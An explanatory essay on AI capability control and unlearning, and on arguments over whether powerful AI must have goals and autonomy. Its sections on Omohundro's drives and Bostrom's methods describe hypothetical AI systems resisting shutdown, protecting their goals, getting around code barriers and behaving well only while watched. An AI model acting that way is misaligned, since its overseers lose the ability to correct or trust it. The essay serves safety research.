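# Capability control: can a powerful AI be made less capable in some respects and keep its power?

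## What capability control is, and what the all-or-nothing claim says

Capability control reduces the risk from an AI system by limiting what the system can do. Motivation selection shapes what the system aims to do. Suppose a company wants a chemistry model that will not help anyone make nerve gas. It can keep the model from learning how to make nerve gas, which is capability control. Or it can teach the model all of chemistry and try to give it aims that rule out helping a poisoner, which is motivation selection. "Capability" here means whatever a system can do when it tries to do a task someone gives it, whether or not its operator normally allows it.

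An old objection, the all-or-nothing claim, is that capability control cannot work on a highly capable system because intelligence cannot be separated into parts. On this view, removing the system's goals, its autonomy, or one dangerous skill also removes its usefulness. The objection combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Bostrom's four methods

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that outthink people in practically every field. *Capability control method*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, still lists the same methods under the same names.

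Bostrom got to his division by elimination. The natural way to make a new machine safe is to watch it on trial and release it once it has behaved well for long enough. He argued that this fails for a superintelligence, since a system capable of strategic planning can behave well for exactly as long as anyone is checking. That leaves acting on its abilities or on its wants. And somebody has to do it in advance, because a system that has already gained a decisive advantage over everyone else can resist. On the side of abilities he listed four methods:

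- Boxing confines the system to surroundings where it can do no harm, for instance by taking away robot arms and network connections or by allowing it only yes-or-no answers.
- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that the system gets more of what it wants by cooperating than by rebelling.
- Stunting limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, through slow hardware, a small memory or a restricted supply of data.
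- Tripwires test the system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity.

Motivation selection also has four varieties, according to the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*. Direct specification means writing down the goals or rules, and domesticity means giving the system modest goals. Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out the right goals, and augmentation means starting with a mind that has decent motives and making it smarter.

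The line between capability control and motivation selection is a bit unclear. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found the incentive category confusing because it seemed to overlap with motivation selection. Domesticity, a form of motivation selection, resembles boxing in that the system stays within a small sphere, but a domesticated system stays there because its goals give it no reason to leave.

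Of the four methods, only stunting makes the system itself less able. Boxing, incentives and tripwires leave its intelligence unchanged. The all-or-nothing claim, that intelligence cannot be reduced selectively, is therefore an objection only to stunting.

### The stunting dilemma

Stunting makes a system less useful, which Bostrom described as a dilemma. A system that is limited too little may still be intelligent enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, which would defeat the limit, while one that is limited too much is "just another piece of dumb software". He granted that the dumb software is safe. But it does little about the larger danger, because an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) remains possible, and some other, unstunted system would set it off a little later.

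Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, takes up that last point. Grace compared capability control to slowing down AI research, since both help in the short term while people look for a better solution. She then wondered whether this was too pessimistic. A controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owner's goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

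The most tempting form of stunting is to limit the system's data, for example by giving it only facts about peptide chemistry so that it becomes brilliant only about peptides. Bostrom thought this would fail, for several reasons. Any fact can bear on any topic, given the right background knowledge. A peptide database also carries information about the people who compiled it, because what it includes and omits gives clues to their instruments, the state of their science and even their societies. Even without a database, a superior mind might learn a good deal by examining its own code and circuits, or by reasoning from first principles about what sort of universe and makers would have produced it.

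All of that depends on the premise that the system already has superhuman general intelligence. None of it shows that a model with roughly the abilities of a good chemist could rebuild virology from a peptide database.

Bostrom's view was also milder than the dilemma suggests. He called it imprudent to rely on information deprivation as the main check. He thought that limiting hardware, and even preventing specific cognitive faculties from developing, might serve as auxiliary methods during a system's development, to slow its gains and let people test it at several levels of ability. So he does not hold the all-or-nothing claim. The dilemma describes two bad extremes. To conclude that capability control is impossible, one must also assume that no good setting lies between them, and he did not argue for that.

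The dilemma also treats capability as a single quantity. Grace asked her readers whether it would be easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount, given that it will probably have many capabilities at different levels, and they disagreed. One commenter thought it would be harder, because the more parts a mind has, the harder it is to change some and keep the others constant. The commenter's example was stimulant drugs, which speed up the whole human mind and leave people angry and underfed. Another thought it would be easier, and proposed a blacklist of forbidden subjects that included programming. Someone replied that the ban on programming might be impossible, because grasping structure is probably integral to general intelligence. A further comment on *Superintelligence 13* pointed to "the book's implicit assumption that smart things are agents", which the whole discussion had taken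 for granted. The worries about programming and about agents are separate, so answering one would not answer the other.

### Agency, autonomy and generality

Agency is acting to bring something about. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a different degree. An agent represents its surroundings and options, has goals, assigns expected values to its possible actions, chooses among them, plans over time and monitors itself, learns when outcomes differ from what it expected, and does all this more or less without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room and starts up when dust collects has a little of most of these capacities, and Chai and Railton see no good reason not to call it an agent, as long as we remember how low its profile is.

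Autonomy, the last item on that list, is the degree to which a system uses its other capacities without anyone intervening. Generality is the range of different problems that a system can handle. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, but it has almost no generality. "Highly capable" in the all-or-nothing claim has to mean both skilled and general, because otherwise a pocket calculator, which is skilled only at arithmetic, would be a counterexample.

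### The four claims

With those words in hand, the objection comes apart as follows:

1. The goals claim: a system cannot be highly capable without having goals of its own.
2. The autonomy claim: a system cannot be highly capable without being able and inclined to act for long stretches undirected.
3. The domain claim: no one can remove one dangerous skill and keep the skills close to it.
4. The level claim: no level of limitation leaves a system both useful and safe.

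People who hold one of these often hold the others, but none of them follows from the rest.

Take the goals claim and a driverless taxi. The taxi steers, brakes and makes split-second decisions with no time to consult anybody, so it has considerable autonomy, and yet the passenger chooses the destination. Chai and Railton note that most current AI agents are like this: people set the end goal from outside, and the system forms only the sub-goals and plans. If every highly capable system turned out to be a sort of taxi, the autonomy claim would be true and the goals claim false. (The orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, concerns which goals a system might have. It leaves open whether a system must have any.)

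An opposite example would refute the autonomy claim and leave the goals claim untouched. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. A brilliant oracle that cared about the accuracy of its answers, but could not carry on with anything after finishing one, would have a goal of its own and never act at length. That would not make it safe, as Armstrong and his co-authors found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

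The domain claim could be true even of a system that is not an agent. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, only makes predictions, so people do not usually count it as an agent. A successor could know all of biology and be just as passive. There might still be no way to remove its knowledge of how to make a virus spread faster without ruining its knowledge of vaccines. Proving that the system has no goals or autonomy would not solve that problem.

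The level claim can fail even where the domain claim holds. If dangerous virology cannot be removed on its own, a developer might remove all of biology instead. The model would then be useless to a hospital, but it could still draft contracts and repair software. If biology was the only danger, the developer has found a level of limitation that is both useful and safe. The reverse can also happen. A developer might remove virology precisely and still have a model that can break into banks. What counts as useful or safe also depends on the case, since a limit that is more than enough to stop a careless customer from causing harm may do very little against Bostrom's superintelligence.

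### How a model comes to have abilities

Most of the experiments relevant to these claims use neural networks, especially large language models. A neural network is a long calculation, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it, often many billions of them. A model's abilities come from the values of its weights.

Training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, so confident mistakes are expensive. The training program works out how the loss *L* would change with a small change in each weight *w*,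 and moves every weight a little way downhill:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. Then it does the same with the next batch of text, and so on for a very long time.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Nobody picks the skills one by one. The model learns some chemistry, for example, because predicting the next word in a chemistry paper requires it. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the arithmetic can be exactly the same. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it (by checking whether the code runs, for instance), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since nobody has to supply a correct answer to copy, reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no one was able to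 demonstrate.

None of these stages puts knowledge of virology in a labeled place in the weights, so a developer cannot look it up and delete it. One option is data filtering, or leaving the material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The other is unlearning, or changing an already trained model so that it loses the chosen knowledge or skill, usually by some special form of fine-tuning.

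### What counts as removal

Call the knowledge or skill to be removed the forget domain, and everything that should survive the removal the retain domain. A removal is clean if it passes a test with three parts:

1. Performance on the forget domain falls to the level of a model that never learned it.
2. Performance on the retain domain is unharmed.
3. The ability does not return cheaply.

The table below illustrates this with invented scores on four-option multiple-choice tests, where blind guessing gives 25%. The last column shows the virology score after fine-tuning on a few hundred virology examples.

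| Model | Virology (forget) | Other biology (retain) | Virology after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 80% | – |
| Reference model, never taught virology | 33% | 80% | 39% |
| Edit A | 34% | 61% | 40% |
| Edit B | 34% | 79% | 70% |
| Edit C | 34% | 79% | 40% |

The target for virology is 33%, not the 25% expected from guessing, because a model that knows the rest of biology can rule out some wrong options. Edit A removed virology but also lowered the score on other biology by 19 points. If every attempted edit had a similar result, the domain claim would look strong.

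Edit B looks perfect in every column but the last. Training on the same few hundred examples raised the reference model's score by 6 points and Edit B's by 36, nearly back to the original model's score. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the edit had only stopped the model from using it. The relearning test checks for this by retraining a model on the removed subject to see how quickly the ability returns. Edit C passes this test and the other two parts as well.

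A virology score of 10% would be well below chance, and would not show that the capability had been successfully removed. A model can score that low only if it identifies the right answers and avoids them, or if it refuses to answer and the grader marks the refusals wrong.

"Cheaply" has to be a comparison, because anyone with enough money can teach a model virology from scratch. The fair standard is what it costs to teach the reference model the same ability. A true reference model requires a second, expensive pretraining run without the material. An experimenter who cannot afford one may use the guessing score instead, but in this example that would require the score to fall 8 points too far.

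Access restriction blocks the use of an ability that the model still has, for example with a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and rejects the dangerous ones. With a good classifier, the original model in the table would give the public no virology, but it would still score 72% for anyone who has the weights. A developer can exempt a vaccine laboratory from the restriction and can remove it quickly. But the protection lasts only while the restriction is in place, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier. Access restriction also provides no evidence for or against the domain claim, because it doesn't attempt to remove the skill.

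Refusal training doesn't fit neatly into either category. Fine-tuning a model to decline virology questions changes its weights, as unlearning does, and may reduce its virology score to zero. The relearning test distinguishes lost knowledge from withheld answers. If training on a handful of examples brings the answers back, the model had learned to withhold them.

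## Arguments that powerful intelligence brings goals and autonomy with it

The claim that powerful intelligence brings goals with it and the claim that it brings autonomy are both older than any system on which they could have been tested, so most of the support for them comes from arguments about what intelligence is. This section starts with the orthogonality thesis because people on both sides cite it, even though it settles neither claim.

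### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. More or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, and could keep that goal as it became more intelligent.

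He acknowledged that a very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice.

The orthogonality thesis can be drawn as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Every point is an agent with some final goal, so the graph has no place for a capable system without one. The thesis therefore separates capability only from *which* goal a system has. Bostrom came close to asking whether a capable system must have a goal at all when he imagined a cognitive system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. But he raised this case only to say that the thesis could still hold, provided that someone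 could build such a system to pursue any given goal.

*The Value Alignment Problem*, a philosophy paper, rejects the thesis for one class of systems. It argues that a fully autonomous AI would have to maintain itself, as a living thing does, and would therefore have purposes of its own. Presumably one of these would have to be keeping itself going, which would limit the goals such a system could have. But this gives no reason to think that every capable system maintains itself, and the paper favours building software tools for particular tasks.

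The thesis is about which agents are possible, so the only way to refute it is to show that there is some final goal no highly capable agent could hold. A brilliant system with no final goal would not be a counterexample.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that troublesome behaviour comes with capability. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. When he presented the paper at a conference, in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example was a robot that plays chess. The argument goes roughly like this:

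1. If the robot makes its own software more efficient, it plays better chess from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, and then it would spend its whole future on something other than chess. So it has a reason to study itself closely first, and to make its goal explicit.
3. If it also plays checkers, it has to weigh one game against the other. Inconsistent weighing wastes resources, so it moves toward a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.
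4. A robot that stops valuing chess will win less chess, so it protects its utility function from changes.
5. A robot that is switched off wins no games, so it resists the off switch.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it acquires them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom this hurts.

Omohundro also thought it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves. If a developer put operating-system barriers around the robot's code, the robot would treat them as another problem to solve whenever changing the code served its goals. If the developer instead gave it a revulsion against modifying itself, it could build a second program to carry out the forbidden computations.

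Omohundro's argument begins by defining an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. None of its six steps produces a goal in a system that lacks one, so the argument can't support the claim that powerful intelligence brings goals with it. It addresses only what follows once a system has a goal.

Bostrom's version has the same condition. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without having a drive to do it, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

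A program's reason to resist shutdown also depends on how far into the future its goal extends. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a chess program's goal is to win as many games as possible over ten years, that it wins 1,000 games a year, and that its owner has a 10% chance of switching it off for good tomorrow. Disabling the switch saves it 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected wins. If that takes as long as five games, the program gains far more wins than it loses. Now suppose its goal is only to win the current game, which will be over in an hour. A shutdown tomorrow wouldn't affect that goal, and disabling the switch to prevent it would only take time away from the game. The program still has a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down within the hour. But the two programs can be equally good at chess and planning, even though only the first has a reason to resist its owner over the next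 ten years.

The premise to test is that capable systems act on final goals that reach beyond their current task. It would count against Omohundro if a system that plans very well left its off switch and barriers alone without being trained to, even when interfering would help it finish the task. His definition makes an exception for tendencies that someone has counteracted, so a model trained to accept shutdown is not a counterexample.

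### Hard problems as search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins his argument with what it takes to solve a hard problem. In September 2021 he debated this with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, over several sessions on a chat server that MIRI had set up. Ngo had suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic.

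Yudkowsky replied that the problems he cares about are searches for an action whose result scores well. Write *x* for the action, *f*(*x*) for its result and *s* for the scoring rule. Solving the problem means finding an *x* for which *s*(*f*(*x*)) is high. For a bridge, *x* is the design, *f* is physics, and *s* might be strength minus cost. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, too many to try them all. A good solver needs ways to break the problem into subproblems, predict what will happen and drop dead ends early, and these work for many different *f* and *s*. Yudkowsky claims that a training process that optimizes hard enough will usually find such general patterns before it finds a separate solution for every problem.

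As an example, he said that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thinks that proving theorems, chipping stone axes and manipulating people also have more in common than they seem to. He sees a hint of this in human history, since people design cars without having a part of the brain that evolved for designing cars.

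Ngo asked about a planner that only writes plans for people to read and doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment about a system that seems safe because it only ever solves hypothetical problems. If someone gives it a description of the actual world as its next hypothetical, it will produce plans that work in reality, including any that would be disastrous for the people who follow them, even though nothing inside it has changed. He therefore places the danger in the structure of planning itself. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a similar point about an oracle that only outputs plans. If someone needs a very powerful plan, it is hard to specify a search for one that doesn't also kill everybody, no matter who makes the decisions.

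This is a good reason not to relax about planners, but it is weak support for the goals claim, because anyone who makes the argument has already granted that a capable planner with no goals of its own is a coherent thing to build. Yudkowsky granted this himself. He said such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, and doubted that ordinary training would produce one. He also said that his model of intelligence rules out very little. For instance, it allows for a superhuman prover of formal theorems that is not agentic, which he thought would be much easier to build than an AI that does alignment research. He was worried about which systems people will get first with methods like today's.

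Ngo's best evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky called it a huge collection of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers to such a model would not by itself produce general intelligence. His view would be impossible to refute if every capable system that isn't an agent counted as shallow, but he and Ngo agreed that shallowness could be checked by giving a system problems slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a shallow model could learn to compute 27 × 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had already shown those two skills to be awfully close. The evidence against him would therefore be a system that copes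 well with unfamiliar problems, and so isn't shallow, but only solves problems in the subjects it learned.

Deep learning had produced powerful capabilities without recursive self-improvement, an idea prominent in Yudkowsky's earlier thinking. In a later conversation, Ngo asked him, in effect, whether this surprise should also lower confidence in the argument from search. Yudkowsky answered that the two ideas are very different and that the one about search is significantly simpler.

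### "Wanting" in the behaviourist sense

By 2023 language models had become much more useful without any obvious wants, and people were asking when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a post that opens with an apology for being vague. He deliberately used "want" in a thin, behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside.

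A long-horizon task, such as a large and novel engineering project, is full of unforeseen obstacles. To finish it, a system has to notice each one, get around it and turn back toward the same end. Soares defined wanting as this kind of behavior, so he thought its connection to long-horizon ability was almost tautological. In the passage that readers of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argued over most, he wrote that to imagine success at such tasks without more wanting was to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

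Critics found the definition too easy to satisfy. Suppose someone asks a language model how to reach a goal, given everything that has gone wrong so far, then follows its advice and asks again. The person and the model together keep heading for the goal, though the model on its own wants nothing. Others doubted the link between the length of a task and wanting. A novelist can plant foreshadowing by deciding how the book ends, writing that down, and working toward the note, which doesn't take much tenacity. Someone on Soares's side replied that a model that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something, and that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question.

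That reply seems right, but it concedes most of what the claim about goals depends on. The driverless taxi from the discussion of autonomy gets around roadworks and keeps heading for the airport, so it "wants" to reach the airport in Soares's sense, even though the passenger chose the destination. Success at long tasks may well require persistence, which is relevant to the autonomy claim, but a system can persist in pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied.

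A fairly direct way to test whether a system has goals of its own is to give it a long task with one aim, then the same task with the opposite aim. If it pursues both equally persistently and drops each when told to stop, the goal came from the instructions. If the same unrequested aim keeps appearing under many different instructions, the system has something more like a goal of its own. One critic of Soares predicted that AIs would manage long tasks, such as writing whole books, without any goal that carries over from one situation to another. A highly capable system in which such goals never appeared would support this prediction.

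Yudkowsky and Soares continue the same line of thought in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to keep going when something blocks its way, and that in this sense an AI will learn to want things whether or not anyone intends it.

*A structural account of agency, with implications for alignment*, by an independent researcher, tries to show that powerful intelligence cannot be separated from goals and autonomy. A self-driving car's computer has to notice when following its route would mean leaving the road. According to the essay, the same ability lets a system notice when an instruction no longer matches what the instructor meant, so any system that can drive well can also refuse instructions. The author proposes measuring the capacity to refuse across a series of AI systems of increasing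 skill at hard tasks. A very skilled system with much less of this capacity than its peers would refute the theory. But the essay also holds that most current systems are not agents by its definition, so a defender could easily dismiss a counterexample by saying that the system is not an agent. Showing that a system can refuse instructions also falls well short of showing that it has goals.

### Coherence and the money pump

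Step 3 of Omohundro's argument has become a separate argument that competition, or a system's reflection on its own preferences, will remove inconsistencies from those preferences until the system behaves as if it were maximising something.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay 1 to swap what it has for anything it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Cash left |
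|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 100 |
| 1 | A and 1 | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 | A | 97 |

After one round of trades, the agent has what it started with and is 3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has 1 left. It agreed to every trade, and each one was an improvement by its own preferences. Omohundro gave an example without a trader, in which somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles burning petrol.

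No utility function *u* can describe this agent, since it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which would make *u*(A) larger than itself. An agent whose choices fit a utility function can't fall into the loop. A theorem going back to John von Neumann extends this to choices under uncertainty. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ. Omohundro concluded that an agent either behaves like this or is open to exploitation, and that an AI which can inspect itself will fix every such weakness it has the resources to fix.

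Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that behaving as if one maximised a utility function is trivial, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot twitches at each moment, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for a rock, and for any rule that specifies an action after each observation. It even works for the agent in the table, if the agent's preferences are over whole sequences of trades and it enjoys trading.

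So we can't use the theorem to predict how a system will behave without specifying what its utility function is about. If that function concerns how the world turns out some years from now, then resisting shutdown and gathering resources follow fairly naturally. But that is an assumption about the system's goals, and it doesn't follow from coherence.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the other half of the argument, that an agent without a utility function must lose out. One of the theorem's conditions is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley pointed out that an agent can do neither. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and A⁺ is A with a bonus of 1. If the agent were exactly indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A⁺ to B. An agent with a gap in its preferences still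 has no preference between A⁺ and B, much as somebody torn between careers in law and music is still torn after the law firm raises its offer by a pound. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need *u*(A) = *u*(B) = *u*(A⁺), even though the agent prefers A⁺ to A.

A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering B for A⁺, and then A for B. An agent that takes both offers ends up with A when it could have kept A⁺. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A⁺ to get B, it then refuses to trade B for A, because A is worse than A⁺. It loses nothing, and its preferences still have the gap. Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build agents that have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, and so wouldn't give up anything to influence which they get.

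The rule does require the agent to remember which options it has turned down. Once the agent has swapped A⁺ for B, it behaves for the rest of that episode as though it preferred B to A, so after enough choices it may become hard to tell from an agent whose preferences were complete from the start.

Even if both replies are right, circular preferences still harm an agent that cares about what it ends up with, can't see the loop coming, and meets someone who exploits it. Training that rewards results will tend to remove such preferences wherever they lower the score. This makes a system consistent about whatever the score measures, but may have no effect on its other preferences. An experimenter can test this by offering models of increasing ability the same sets of choices and counting the loops and gaps in their preferences. If gaps persist in very capable models without lowering their performance,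 that would be evidence against the idea that intelligence drives a system toward a single utility function.

### Ngo on agency as something training has to select for

Ngo proposes instead that agency is a bundle of abilities, and that a system acquires each one only if its training rewards it. He lists six: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, sensitivity to large-scale and long-term effects, coherence in sticking to one goal, and flexibility in adapting plans. Each is a matter of degree, as in Chai and Railton's profile. A system can do very sophisticated work without pursuing any goal, as the human visual system does.

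In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo explained why the human case might mislead people. Humans evolved in surroundings where they had to be physically active to survive and had no maths problems to solve. The genome is also too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours active and adaptable learners. Neither is true of a neural network that learns from text. Evolution has optimised human brains very little for science and a great deal for getting ahead of other people, so Ngo thought it should be easier to build an AI that is exceptional at science than one that is exceptional at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but thought Ngo would keep overestimating how far anyone could push scientific ability before the other abilities emerged too, because Ngo did not know what they have in common. Ngo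 answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, since people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities will tend to lump them together.

He also questioned whether goals apply outside ordinary circumstances, as the drives argument requires. Ordering ten coffees makes it slightly more certain that at least one will arrive, but hardly anybody who wants a coffee does this. People mostly understand such a goal within its normal setting, and they would give up on the coffee if getting it somehow required bringing about world peace. An AI might hold its goals in the same way.

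Ngo does not conclude that capable systems will be passive. If agency depends on training, developers can train for it, and he gives several reasons why they might. A system is more valuable if it can find its own ways to reach an assigned goal. Training in open-ended or competitive environments rewards planning ahead. Goals can also extend beyond the setting that produced them. Some people care a great deal about what happens several centuries from now, though evolution never selected for that concern.

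This view is easier to test than most because it predicts a difference between systems trained on short tasks and systems trained on long ones. In the 2021 debate, Ngo described an AI that learns by running scientific experiments lasting hours or days. He expected it to reason well within that span but to lose track of what it was doing if left running for a month, since nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo said that a factor of ten did not surprise him, and Yudkowsky said that a factor of a hundred wouldn't surprise him either. If models trained only on short tasks can sustain very long ones as well as models trained on long tasks, Ngo is wrong, at least about persistence.

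### Drexler on what selection produces

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has long argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he argues that people expect AI to be an agent because every intelligent thing they have met is a product of biological evolution, which works on whole organisms. An organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation comes before everything else, and every mental ability in an animal exists because it served survival and reproduction.

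Machine learning selects other things. Training keeps the weights that lower the loss on some task, and engineers keep the architectures and methods that give useful results. Whether a particular system goes on existing doesn't enter into it. Developers can copy a model, update it from outside, start it for one job and discard it afterwards. A fleet of robots can pool what each has learned, so that knowledge persists while no individual has to. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant, often at the cost of their fitness in the wild. (He doesn't find this very reassuring. Systems selected to please people may do great harm by succeeding.)

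He accepts the instrumental convergence argument but objects that people forget it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system can reason about goals without acting on any. He also points out that the claim that capability always brings dangerous autonomy covers every possible design, so one capable design that stays within bounds would refute it.

That is correct, and it leaves the strict form of the goals claim vulnerable, but it does not show what developers will build. Drexler also cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for the idea that intelligence and goals are separate dimensions, and goes on to say that a system can be highly intelligent without autonomous goals. That may be true, but the thesis does not establish it, because it is about which goal an agent has.

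Selecting systems for task performance can produce self-preservation, and the premise that it doesn't is the one most in need of testing. If a model earns reward only when it finishes a long job, and an interruption means no reward, training will favour whatever prevents interruptions, even if nobody put survival in the objective. Drexler lists reinforcement learning among the ways a system might acquire self-preserving behaviour, but he calls the result contingent, meaning that a different training set-up could avoid it.

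Language models are poor evidence on either side because they learn from text by people who want to stay alive, and can imitate them. A language model that tries to avoid a shutdown may be reasoning that it cannot finish its task if it is off, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. A cleaner experiment would use a system that had not been trained on human writing, reward it only for task performance, and give it an off switch that it could disable. If such systems regularly learned to protect themselves even when interruptions did not reduce their reward, that would be strong evidence against Drexler's account of selection.

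### Jebari and Lundborg on specialised goals

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a system can be superintelligent and still have no way of becoming a general agent. Their example is AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. They start from the view that an agent acts on beliefs and desires. Agents differ in how many kinds of situation they can act in, from a thermostat, which is very specialised, to a dog, which is fairly general. If an agent's desires are specialised enough, they say, it can be superintelligent with respect to those desires without being general. They argue that it will also stay specialised, because new desires can only grow out of existing ones, so a machine that desires only to win at Go could not develop a desire for money or power.

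Ngo published a reply with two main objections, the first of which concerns the definition of intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg defined it as an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals in a wide range of environments, and credited this definition to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. But Legg and Hutter had written only of an ability to achieve goals, by which they meant a very wide variety of goals. If the definition includes the word "its", a rock whose only goal was to behave like a rock would be superintelligent, since it would achieve that goal in nearly every environment.

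His other objection is stronger. If desires can only grow from earlier desires, there is no explanation for the first one. A neural network starts with random weights and no desires. Training then changes the weights from outside, and by the end the network plays to win. Whatever gave the network its first aim could give it others, if the training environment were rich enough. Evolution similarly produced animals with many desires, though it has none itself.

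After that exchange, the argument still has some force for a system whose weights no longer change, since it may have no way to get from Go to anything else. The argument has much less force for a system that is still learning. An experimenter could keep training a narrow system on its one subject, with more and more computing power, and look for competence or persistent aims outside that subject. Either would refute Jebari and Lundborg, but their absence would reveal very little about systems that train on everything at once.

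### Whether agency comes in parts

The most thorough argument that intelligence can be separated from goals and autonomy divides an effective agent into four parts: goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. A person has all four, but they are often split between different parties. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the goals come from the patient's wishes and the doctor supplies everything else. A management consultant may provide the planning and much of the awareness, while the client sets the goals and acts. A company's board makes plans for a legal entity that has no mind. So an AI might make excellent plans for other people's goals without having any of its own.

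The examples show that the parts can be in different places, but not that each part can exist without the others. The doctor and the consultant are complete agents who have put their own goals aside for the job, which is why clients worry about conflicts of interest. A developer who trains a very strong planner might get one with motives of its own, which would slant its plans in ways a client could find hard to detect. The parts may also work less well when they come from different sources. What is worth noticing depends on the goal, so somebody who assembles awareness without knowing the goal will leave out things that matter to it. Yudkowsky's hypothetical planner raises a further difficulty, because anyone who connects a strong planner to a goal and a means of acting has built a whole agent again.

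One useful test would keep the planner fixed, change the goal it receives, and check whether the plans change completely or still share something that none of the goals calls for. Another would compare a system assembled from separate parts with a unified one of similar size on the same difficult work. If the unified system did much better and kept its lead, the claim that powerful intelligence brings goals with it would still be false, because the assembled system would be a counterexample, but few developers would choose to build it.

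## Designs for powerful systems that do not act on their own

If a planner, its goal and its means of acting can come from different sources, a developer could try to build only the planner. Researchers have proposed several versions of this since 2012. They differ in what they leave out: the power to act, a long-lived goal, knowledge of people, or any stake in the outcome.

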